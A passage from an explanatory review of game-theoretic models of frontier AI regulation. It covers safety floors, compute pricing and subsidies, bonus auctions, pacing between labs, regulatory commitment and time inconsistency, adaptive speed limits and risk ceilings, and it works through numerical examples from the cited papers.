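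The second feature no longer holds when regulation comes with support that strengthens the covered lab. Suppose the lab held to the safety floor of 0.8 gets a public computing grant that doubles the speed it achieves with each unit of effort. Its effective speed is then 0.4, higher than the 0.333 it reached without regulation. Facing a faster rival, the uncovered lab cuts its safety from 0.667 to 0.652. Overall safety is still higher than with no rule (0.731 compared with 0.667), but only because the covered lab is both safe and likely to win.

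In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that, under many of the conditions they tried, subsidising the lab that considers a disaster more costly does less for safety than subsidising its rival. The rival responds to a stronger competitor by cutting corners on safety, and the more careful lab may not be able to make up for it.

### Changing the price of compute or the number of labs

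A floor directly constrains the quantity the regulator cares about, but many proposals change the conditions of the race instead. In the main model of Jensen and colleagues, a government or a powerful supplier first sets the price of computing power. After seeing the price, the labs simultaneously decide how much to buy and how to split it between safety and performance. A lab is more likely to win the better it performs relative to its rivals, and a disaster harms every lab.

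A lab that spends compute X_p on performance and X_s on safety reaches performance p = B·X_p^β and safety s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

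Doubling both uses of compute multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, this lowers s by about 16% if θ is 1.5 and raises it by about 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, when labs are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Labs buy less compute when it is expensive, which helps only if safety would have fallen behind as they grew.

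A regulator that sets a compute price has to estimate how labs will respond just to know whether the policy will help. It doesn't need that estimate if it sets a safety floor that binds every lab and measures all safety work. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model algebraically, so they found equilibria numerically and accepted a claim if it held at every set of values they tested. The labs in their model also can't enter or leave the race, which rules out one of the main responses to a high price.

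Jensen and colleagues report that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 1 as the regulator wants. The other labs can no longer compete, so the subsidised lab has little reason to hurry and plenty of cheap compute to spend on safety. This result depends on the lab caring about performance only as a way to win. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety, so a government that ran out of money or resolve halfway might do worse than one that never started. Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about moderate policies from extreme ones.

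Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar reversal that depends on the number of competitors. In their model, each firm chooses once between speed and safety, and policy works by changing the incentives for that choice. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks). Whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its development. In that case, limiting compute could reduce safety.

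Above the critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would harm each firm whether or not it raced, so staying out gives it little protection and forfeits the chance of winning. Such firms may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. The floor that raised both labs' payoffs to 0.4 is appealing for the same reason.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public AI project as policies that can improve welfare in some environments. A public project adds a competitor, whereas consolidation removes one, but it can still help because it puts safety before speed and so encourages private firms to be more careful, much as lab B slowed when lab A did.

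### Rewarding labs that exceed the floor

If a regulator only sets a minimum standard, developers do exactly what it requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get them to do more. The regulator first announces a minimum compliance level and a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Developers then decide simultaneously whether to take part and how much to spend on compliance, without knowing how much their rivals stand to gain. The regulator rejects models below the minimum, pairs the rest at random and gives the bonus to the more compliant model in each pair. Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because developers can't recover what they spent if they lose.

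Without the bonus, a developer spends just enough to reach the minimum if deployment is worth more to it than that cost, and otherwise stays out. The bonus leads every developer that takes part to spend more than the minimum requires. Suppose reaching the minimum costs 0.5, on a scale where the most valuable model is worth 1. By the paper's formula for evenly spread values, a developer that values deployment at 0.6 and the bonus at 0.2 would spend 0.5 without the bonus and about 0.555 with it. A developer that values deployment at only 0.48 would stay out without the bonus, but the chance of a bonus worth 0.2 to it is enough to bring it in.

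In simulations of developers with assumed valuations, Bornstein and colleagues find that the bonus raises compliance by more than 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with the floor alone. The comparison does not include what the bonus costs the public.

The design in effect makes developers compete on safety, but it leaves out the race to release first, since a developer's gain from deployment doesn't depend on whether a rival deploys earlier. If it did, a frontier lab might forgo the bonus and meet only the minimum standard so it could release sooner. The bonus also goes to whichever model scores better on the regulator's measure of compliance, so unmeasured safety work would suffer at least as much as under a minimum standard alone.

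### Safety rules that leave speed free

In the race example, a floor on safety automatically limits speed because labs can put their effort only into safety or speed. In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power among three uses, which are capability research, safety research and services for customers. After any common rule is in place, they simultaneously choose a share for research and keep it throughout a *takeoff period*. The period begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

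Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, and Gan compares this benefit with what a lab gives up by waiting. With N labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. If one rule moved all the labs together, the threshold would be just r, or 0.25 percentage points, because a shared delay doesn't change who wins and the whole hazard counts rather than one lab's third of it.

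| | Share of compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit on research, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 6% |

A limit that one lab adopts alone achieves 27% of what it would achieve if it bound all three labs. That is close to the 30% in the three-lab race example, although Gan's model is built quite differently.

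The third row is the most important for safety standards. When every lab has to spend five times as much on safety, risk falls by about 21 percentage points, but the labs also move compute from customers to research, and development speeds up because it has become less dangerous. If the regulator combined the same safety requirement with the best common limit on research, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

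The labs in the model readily give up customer services because income from customers during the takeoff doesn't count towards their payoff. Real labs depend on that income, so they would probably not speed up as much. The model is still useful because a regulator could overlook this response if it assumed that every hour of computing used for safety was taken from the race.

Gan applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab remains free to choose its research share and gains as much as before from going faster. Its audits can still lower risk by raising safety effort, as in the third row. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so the argument covers only the accord's effect on speed.

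The percentages deserve little weight. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then chooses the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the best common limit lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race.

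The best common limit also maximises the labs' own expected payoff, which does not count what the public loses while it waits. This limit stretches the takeoff to 69 months. If the delay is capped at 12 months, even a rule that binds every lab leaves the risk at 47%.

A regulator could also weaken the race without limiting speed. If every lab had to publish its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research created. Gan shows that labs would then slow down on their own to the pace of the common limit. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who also see published findings.

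### When labs can pace themselves

In the races so far, labs choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speeds, with no regulator. The danger depends only on how far the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, but a disaster ends both firms' profits.

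*Pacing* means that the leading firm keeps to the speed of safety research, g, once it reaches the threshold. A racing firm moves at speed 1. Whether the firms pace depends on the hazard they would face if they raced. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant whenever capability exceeds safety.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, because each can guarantee itself more by racing forever.
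- If it is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but an unconditional race is not. The leader would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level at the threshold each earn 0.4 by pacing and about 0.345 by racing. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. A rule announced in advance could help just by giving each firm reason to expect the other to pace. Once both expect it, neither gains by racing, so the rule would need little enforcement.

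Below 0.5, the regulator would have to force both firms to act against their own interests. It might well want to, because the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, so the public would probably want them to pace at hazards where they prefer to race. Faster safety research makes the regulator's job easier by lowering the two thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 when g = 0.9.

In some models, danger does not restrain a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so even a much larger catastrophe does not deter them. The risk doesn't cancel in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the leading firm lowers the danger for both firms when it pauses. To judge whether fear of disaster will help restrain developers, a regulator would need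 to know whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer or whether a rival would soon create the same danger.

Pacing also requires firms to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In the middle range of hazards, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm that secretly raced could build models that raised its profits 84% above what it would earn by pacing. A regulator that required prompt disclosure of internal capabilities could keep the lag below this limit. The threat of a renewed race would then keep both firms at a safe pace without any limit on speed.

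## Can a regulator hold to its rule, and should it fix the rule before it knows the risks?

A rule announced in advance changes what developers do only if they expect the regulator to keep it. In the race models, the regulator sets its standard once and never revisits it. A real regulator can amend its rule. It may want to because developers have already acted and the rule can no longer influence them, or because it has learned something about the risks. Amending the rule for the first reason tends to destroy its effect, but amending it in response to new information can improve it.

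### Why a regulator that can revise its rule moves last

A policy is *time inconsistent* if the rule that was best to announce is no longer best to apply once people have responded to it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, so the government pays. People who foresee this build there even if the government has said it won't pay.

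The same thing happens with a safety standard. Once developers have done their safety work, changing the standard no longer changes that work. The response term drops out of the regulator's calculation, so the regulator wants the same standard as it would in simultaneous play.

A regulator can do worse by setting its rule after a developer has made its choice than by moving simultaneously. If the developer knows the rule will come later, it can use its choice to influence the rule.

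### A developer that declines to get better at safety

Suppose a regulator chooses a safety standard s to maximise s − cs²/2, where s is the public benefit and cs²/2 is the developer's compliance cost. The cost parameter c starts at 1, but the developer can cut it to 0.5 by spending 0.3 on better tools, such as automated testing. These numbers are illustrative.

If the regulator sets the standard after seeing c, it chooses s = 1/c. Without the investment, the standard is 1 and the developer pays 0.5 to comply. With the investment, the standard rises to 2, and the developer pays 1.0 to comply plus 0.3 for the tools.

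| | Standard | Developer's total cost | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule follows, developer doesn't invest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule follows, developer invests | 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Binding standard, developer doesn't invest | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Binding standard, developer invests | 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A developer that moves first therefore doesn't invest. It would refuse even if the tools were free, because its compliance bill would double. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*, in which good performance leads to a tougher target.

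If the regulator moves first and commits to a standard of 2, the developer invests, because its cost is 1.3 if it invests and 2.0 if it doesn't. The regulator's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and society still gains after the cost of the tools is subtracted. If both move at the same time, there are two equilibria in which neither side randomises. Either the developer doesn't invest and the standard is 1, or it invests and the standard is 2. If the developer moves first, it doesn't invest and the standard is 1, which is the worse of the two equilibria for the regulator.

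The commitment is hard to keep because, if the developer refuses to invest, the regulator gets 0 by holding to 2 and 0.5 by retreating to 1. A developer that is sure the regulator will retreat refuses to invest and pays 0.5. But the regulator doesn't need perfect credibility. If the developer thinks the regulator will hold firm with probability p, refusing costs the developer 0.5 + 1.5p on average, so it invests once p exceeds about 53%.

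Reputation can supply that credibility. Suppose the same choice arises with every generation of models, and a single retreat would end the regulator's credibility for good. Holding firm against a refusal lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 0.5 in each later generation. This is worthwhile if the regulator values each generation at least half as much as the one before. An official who expects to leave office before the next generation may value it less than that, and so back down.

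A law that officials may tighten but never loosen also works here, if its starting standard is high enough. The developer expects the standard to reach 2 if it invests, which would bring its total cost to 1.3. It invests if meeting the starting standard without better tools would cost more than that, which happens when the starting standard is above about 1.61. A promise never to tighten the standard fails because, with the standard held at 1, the tools would save the developer only 0.25, less than their price.

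Giving the job to a stricter agency doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agency counts each unit of safety twice and so maximises 2s − cs²/2. It would set a standard of 2 for a developer that hadn't invested and 4 for one that had. The developer would pay 2.0 without investing and 4.3 if it invested, so it would again refuse to invest. The stricter agency's standard still depends on the developer's own costs, which is why the developer refuses.

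### Deadlines for cleaner cars

American car regulation in the 1970s is the classic case of a standard that required technology the industry didn't yet have. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required a 90% cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by model year 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The law set fines of up to $10,000 per car and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the deadlines by one year if companies had tried in good faith and failed.

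The EPA refused a delay in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in early 1973, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then granted the delay and set weaker interim standards. Congress and the EPA postponed the targets again in 1974 and 1975. In 1977, Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide deadline to 1981, and loosened the target for nitrogen oxides. Lawmakers have since postponed some AI rules too.

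The threat to keep most of the industry's new cars off the market resembles the standard of 2 after a refusal, because carrying it out would have hurt the public too. The threat to enforce the interim standards was easier to believe. The retreat was only partial, since the interim standards were still strict enough that most American cars of model year 1975 had catalytic converters.

In the compliance example, a modest standard is similarly easier to defend. If the developer refused to invest, holding to 1.2 would leave the regulator only 0.02 worse off than retreating to 1. The developer would invest if it expected the standard to stay at 1.2, because its cost would then be 0.66 instead of 0.72. But once it had invested, the regulator would gain 0.16 by tightening to 2. A modest standard therefore reduces the temptation to retreat but creates a temptation to tighten, so the regulator has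 to promise not to tighten it too soon.

Dennis Yao's *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988) models this kind of regulation, with a regulator that sets standards repeatedly without knowing how easily the industry can innovate. Companies in the model have a reason to underinvest in research, because slow progress suggests that a strict standard is out of reach. The US Justice Department alleged something similar when it accused four carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing.

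The delays don't prove time inconsistency. Officials were also learning how well catalysts performed, and the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 changed the priority they gave to fuel economy. A time-consistent regulator might have postponed some deadlines for those reasons alone.

### Developers that move first to shape a standard

In the compliance example, letting firms lead, as Zhang and colleagues propose for most civilian fields, would reward a developer for making safety more expensive. If the standard is always 1/c, the developer pays 1/(2c), which falls as c rises. A developer that could lock itself into a design with c = 2 would face a standard of 0.5 and pay 0.25, half of what it pays at c = 1. The regulator's payoff would also halve, from 0.5 to 0.25.

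Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell study a related move in *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming* (2000). Two firms sell products of different quality, and a regulator is about to set a minimum standard. If the high-quality firm can commit to its quality first, the regulator sets a weaker standard. Compared with the regulator moving first, this benefits the firm and harms society. A company that acts before a rule is set may therefore be trying to weaken it, even if its product is better than its competitor's.

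However, firms don't always do less when they move before the regulator. *Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1999) compares an emissions tax the government fixes in advance with one it sets after a polluter has invested in cleaner production. A monopolist may invest more when the government can't commit, because a cleaner firm does less damage and so faces a lower tax.

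The results differ because the regulator reacts in opposite directions. In the compliance example, cheaper safety leads to a stricter standard, which punishes the investment, whereas in the tax model, cleaner production leads to a lower tax, which rewards it. To predict whether discretion will discourage safety research, we need to know whether developers expect good results to bring tighter or lighter rules.

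Competition can also reverse the incentive. Steven Puller shows in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006) that a firm may innovate to bring about a tighter standard that hurts its rivals more. Suppose two developers start with c = 1, and the regulator sets the standard that suits the best technology available. If one invests, both face a standard of 2. The innovator then pays 1.3 and its rival pays 2.0, compared with 0.5 each before. The innovator pays 0.8 more to comply, but it still gains overall if its rival's higher costs shift more than 0.8 of profit to it. It would lose that advantage if the rival could cheaply copy or license the tools.

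### The price of committing early

A regulator that commits early gives up the chance to use later information. Suppose nobody can influence c, which will turn out to be either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the regulator has to fix the standard in advance, its best choice is 1, which gives it a payoff of 0.75 if c is 0.5 and 0.25 if c is 1.5, or 0.5 on average. If it waits until it knows c, it sets a standard of 2 or 0.67 and gets 1 or 0.33, for an average of 0.667, which is a third higher.

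The regulator could get the same 0.667 without waiting by announcing the formula s = 1/c in advance. This commits the regulator to a *contingent rule*, which fixes how the standard will depend on facts that nobody yet knows. But if the developer chooses c, announcing the formula has the same effect as full discretion, because both reward the developer for keeping c high.

Most compliance costs depend on both luck and effort. Suppose the developer's cost is a without the investment and a/2 with it, where a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The developer has to decide whether to make the 0.3 investment before anyone knows a.

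| Rule | Does the developer invest? | Standard | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, fixed in advance | Yes | 2 | 1.00 |
| Set after seeing the developer's actual cost | No | 2 or 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Formula fixed in advance, based on a alone | Yes | 4 or 1.33 | 1.33 |

The best rule adjusts only to what the developer can't control. For example, a testing requirement might depend on the market price of computing power or on what independent evaluators spend on a test, rather than on a company's own account of its costs. The regulator needs an outside measure of *a*, which may not exist when only a few companies have ever done the work.

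Without such a measure, the regulator has to choose between the fixed number and the flexible rule in the first two rows. Here the fixed number is better, because the investment it brings about is worth more than the lost flexibility. If a could vary by more than about 71% on either side of its average, the flexible rule would be better even though it discourages investment.

### Limits that move with the regulator's knowledge

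The regulator may be unsure whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, which is a more basic uncertainty than compliance costs. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that learns privately about this as it develops the technology. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed payoff. In their model, development is irreversible, and given the same beliefs, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does.

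One rule that gives the best guarantee combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard quota on development. The fee doesn't grow with development, so it doesn't distort the decision to stop. If bad news makes the developer want to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The quota limits a developer that is only mildly optimistic and carries on when society would be better off if it stopped.

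In one of the paper's examples, with simple numbers filled in, the developer gains 1 per unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 per unit if it is harmful. The regulator shares these payoffs but also loses the square of the development level if the technology is harmful. A developer that is 51% sure of a benefit expects to gain 0.02 per unit, so it develops as much as it can. At a level of 10, the developer expects to gain 0.2, and the regulator expects to lose 48.8.

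Suppose the regulator and the developer both start out 80% sure that the technology is beneficial. The paper's formula then gives a quota of 3 and a fee of 1.8, which is all the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing. The regulator is more permissive because it values the fee as revenue. If it didn't, it would set the quota at 1.5.

If the regulator learns too, a quota that changes with its beliefs gives the best guarantee. In the example, a regulator that became 90% sure of a benefit before development started, and expected to learn nothing more, would raise the quota from 3 to 8. At 70%, it would lower the quota to about 1.3. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that the quota should respond only to changes in the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator with little expertise would therefore have little reason to change it.

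In the 2024 model, the developer learns by developing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by waiting, because some dangers become visible only with time. The best guarantee now comes from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself.

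A two-year example shows how such a limit works. A technology is safe with probability 0.7. At full scale, it gives society a benefit of 1 per year if it is safe and a harm of 2 per year if it is dangerous, and nobody can scale it back. The developer bears only half of any harm. After one year, everyone will know whether the technology is safe, whatever happens in the meantime.

Starting at full scale is worth 0.1 per year to society, or 0.2 in total. Waiting a year and then scaling up only if the technology is safe is worth 0.7. The developer would get 0.8 by starting at once and 0.7 by waiting, so it wouldn't wait voluntarily. The best limit is therefore zero in the first year, then full scale if the technology proves safe and zero if it doesn't.

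If people could learn whether the technology was dangerous only by using it, they would learn nothing under a first-year limit of zero. A trial at a tenth of full scale would be worth 0.65, because society would still learn in time to scale up safely and, if the technology proved dangerous, would be stuck with only a small amount of it.

In either version, the regulator does not want to depart from its plan when the second year comes. A regulator that had promised to allow full scale in the second year regardless of the news would want to break that promise if the technology proved dangerous.

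Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this more generally. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against every way the developer might learn and every preference it might have. Other rules can fail in three ways. The developer may speed up or hold back to influence the regulator's next rule. The regulator may rule out some possibilities over time and be left with a rule designed for cases that can no longer arise. Or the regulator may lose interest in enforcing the rule once the technology has advanced.

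Under the theorem's test, a rule is time-consistent if no replacement would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in at least one. A regulator with a firm opinion about which case it is in, as a new administration could well have, might still prefer another rule and accept less protection in the cases it thinks unlikely.

The model also leaves out the compliance problem, because the developer chooses how fast to scale the technology but not how safe to make it. In an extension, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as protective measures catch up, but the developer doesn't choose how much to spend on them. If it did, its incentives might be better than under a standard of 1/c, where making safety cheaper led to a higher standard that the developer didn't want. Improving safety would instead raise the speed limit, which the developer does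 want. However, the developer would also have a stronger reason to make its technology look safe.

### Two promises that may conflict

Some proposals for slowing frontier AI combine a *risk ceiling*, which caps the chance of catastrophe in any month, with a *development deadline*, which limits how late any new capability may arrive, so that a rival abroad can't overtake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both before it knows how productive safety research is. The model uses the same scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, but with a single lab that follows whatever rule the regulator sets.

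Without safety research, the final AI system in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the lab uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity fitted to the scenario, and compliance takes at least 17.2 months. If productivity is *a* times the fitted value, the minimum is 17.2/*a* months.

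The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff plus 12 months of delay. At half the fitted productivity, the lab would need more than 34 months. A regulator that can't rule out productivity below 0.57 of the fitted value therefore can't guarantee both promises, whatever else it does.

Gan's plan needs slightly higher productivity, because the lab also has to develop the AI system. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The lab can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

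Customers would lose much less if the regulator could measure the productivity of safety research, meaning how much it reduces risk, before making its promises. If the regulator has to allow for productivity as low as 0.69, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. If it can rule out productivity below the fitted value, the version of the plan with the smallest loss reduces that value by 4.1% over five years and by about half over the first two.

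A regulator that commits too early may have to break one of its promises. Gan also simulates a simpler way to enforce the ceiling, where the lab slows down only when it reaches the limit. This uses the full 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, but requires 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. In the last two cases, the regulator would have to abandon the ceiling or let the rival catch up. Developers that expected the regulator to abandon the ceiling would have less reason to prepare for it.

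Rules that fix how labs divide their compute avoid this conflict, because the dates no longer depend on how well safety research works, although the risk does. One such rule in Gan's comparison holds capability research to 7.7% of compute and reserves 25% for safety, so the takeoff always lasts 30 months. If safety research turns out to achieve nothing, the slower pace raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system without gaining any protection.

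The ceiling also guarantees less safety than it appears to. A lab that stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months would have about a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The plan's actual risk is far lower because the monthly danger stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator that cared about total risk could cap it directly.

### When learning would not change the rule

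Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information would change the decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests this for rules that divide a lab's compute in constant shares. The regulator must choose the shares before it knows which of 13 versions of safety research is true. The versions differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger systems, and whether danger continues after the takeoff.

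The regulator also has a *service budget*, which in the main comparison lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The rule must stay within this budget and meet a 12-month deadline in all 13 versions. Gan then measures the rule's *regret* in each version, which is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best constant rule for a regulator that knew the truth. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

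In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also speed up capability research, regret never exceeds 0.28 percentage points at any of the budgets Gan considers. A given rule causes the same lost services and delay in all ten, because neither depends on how well the safety research works. The ranking of rules within budget barely changes either, so the regulator would choose almost the same shares whatever it learned. In the earlier example with an uncertain c, by contrast, waiting raised the regulator's payoff by a third because the best standard was three times as high in one case as in the other.

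In the other three versions, each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, because work on making a model reliable may also make it more capable. The rule then causes less delay and less loss to customers than the regulator feared, and a regulator that had known this would have required more safety work. Its worst regret at the 11.5% budget is 5.90 points if customers can use all the compute that the lab frees when the takeoff ends, and 4.86 if they can use none of it. In the first case, finding out whether safety work spills over into capability would remove the regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90.

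A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. When customers can use the freed compute, the rule chosen for the 11.5% budget gives 50% of compute to capability research and 14.5% to safety. At the fitted productivity, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. At a quarter of that productivity, it cuts the chance only from 98% to 97%, but regret is still zero because no constant rule within the budget does better.

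Most regulators that learned the risk was 97% would want to change more than the shares of compute. In Gan's model they can't, because the lab has to finish the takeoff by the deadline and the service budget is fixed. But waiting was valuable in the two-year example because the regulator could keep a dangerous technology switched off. Gan's small regret figures therefore support fixing the division of compute early, as long as the regulator can still stop development or enlarge the budget.

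A rule fixed in advance can still change over time. When the regulator knows the technology, the best constant rule that takes all the extra safety compute from customers leaves a 57.7% chance of catastrophe at the 11.5% budget. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and lowers the share at set capability milestones leaves 51.0%. Keeping the shares constant adds 6.7 percentage points of risk, more than the worst regret from not knowing how safety research works. The regulator could publish the whole schedule on the first day, but it would have to measure capability well enough to know when the lab had reached each milestone.

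## Which assumptions do the results rest on, and do people behave as assumed?

The comparisons between leading and moving simultaneously depend on what each side knows, how developers choose and what the regulator wants.

| Assumption | Results that need it | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developers see the rule before they act | Any gain from leading | The outcome may be the same as in simultaneous play |
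| Developers choose their best response | The leader's best standard or audit rate | The regulator plans for behaviour that doesn't occur |
| The regulator knows developers' costs and gains | Predictions of what a standard will achieve, unless it binds every developer | Leading can be worse than ignoring developers' responses |
| The regulator can measure safety | The benefits of a safety floor | Developers neglect the safety work that nobody measures |
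| The regulator pursues public welfare | The claim that leading helps the public | Leading serves the regulator's other aims |

A leader has to convince developers that it will keep its rule. A rival that the rule doesn't cover can also change the outcome of a race.

### When developers see the rule imperfectly

In the payoff table for light and strict standards, the regulator gets 7 if it commits to the strict standard and 6 in simultaneous play. Suppose the developer learns of the standard from a report that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even this much noise eliminates the leader's advantage. A developer that was certain the regulator would choose the strict standard would dismiss any report of a light one as a mistake and do full safety work anyway. The regulator could then choose the light standard and get 10 instead of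 7. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is a light standard and minimal safety work, the same outcome as in simultaneous play.

If both sides randomise, the regulator regains most of the advantage of moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the regulator chooses the strict standard 99.5% of the time. The developer does full safety work after every "strict" report and after about 24% of "light" reports. The regulator gets about 6.98 on average, or about 6.73 if 10% of reports are wrong. If more than one report in seven is wrong, this equilibrium disappears and only the simultaneous outcome remains.

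Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium the players would reach. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) found that almost all the learning processes they studied allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no first-mover advantage. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that in games with several leaders and followers, at least one leader-follower outcome survives small noise, except when the payoffs are special.

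Bagwell's argument requires the developer to be completely certain of what the regulator will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider this unrealistic, and the example supports them. Suppose a few regulators always set a light standard, perhaps because they lack the staff for anything else. A report of a light standard may then be true. With a 1% error rate, the developer will act on such a report if it thinks more than about 0.5% of regulators always set a light standard. Every other regulator then does best by choosing the strict standard, which gives it a payoff of 6.97, and nobody has to randomise.

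Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use the same payoffs to analyse a developer that either sees the standard or knows it hasn't, rather than one that may have received a false report. The developer sees the standard with probability p, and the regulator knows p but not whether the developer has seen it. If p is at least 3/4, the regulator chooses the strict standard and gets 7, so it keeps its whole advantage even if a quarter of developers never see the standard. If p is 2/3 or less, the outcome without randomising is the same as in simultaneous play.

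### When finding out costs money

Developers may also have to pay to learn what a rule requires. Reading a statute costs little, but a company may need lawyers and months of correspondence to find out how an agency will apply it. A developer that is certain the standard is strict has no reason to pay for confirmation, but if nobody checks the standard, the regulator would rather set a light one. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that any positive cost of observation eliminates the leader-follower equilibrium in which neither side randomises. But Poulsen (2007) explains in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* that a mixed equilibrium close to it still exists when the cost is low.

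Suppose checking the standard lowers the developer's payoff by 0.02. In the mixed equilibrium, the regulator chooses the light standard 1% of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. The developer checks three-quarters of the time and does full safety work unless it finds a light standard. The regulator's payoff is 7, the same as if the developer could see the standard without lowering its own payoff.

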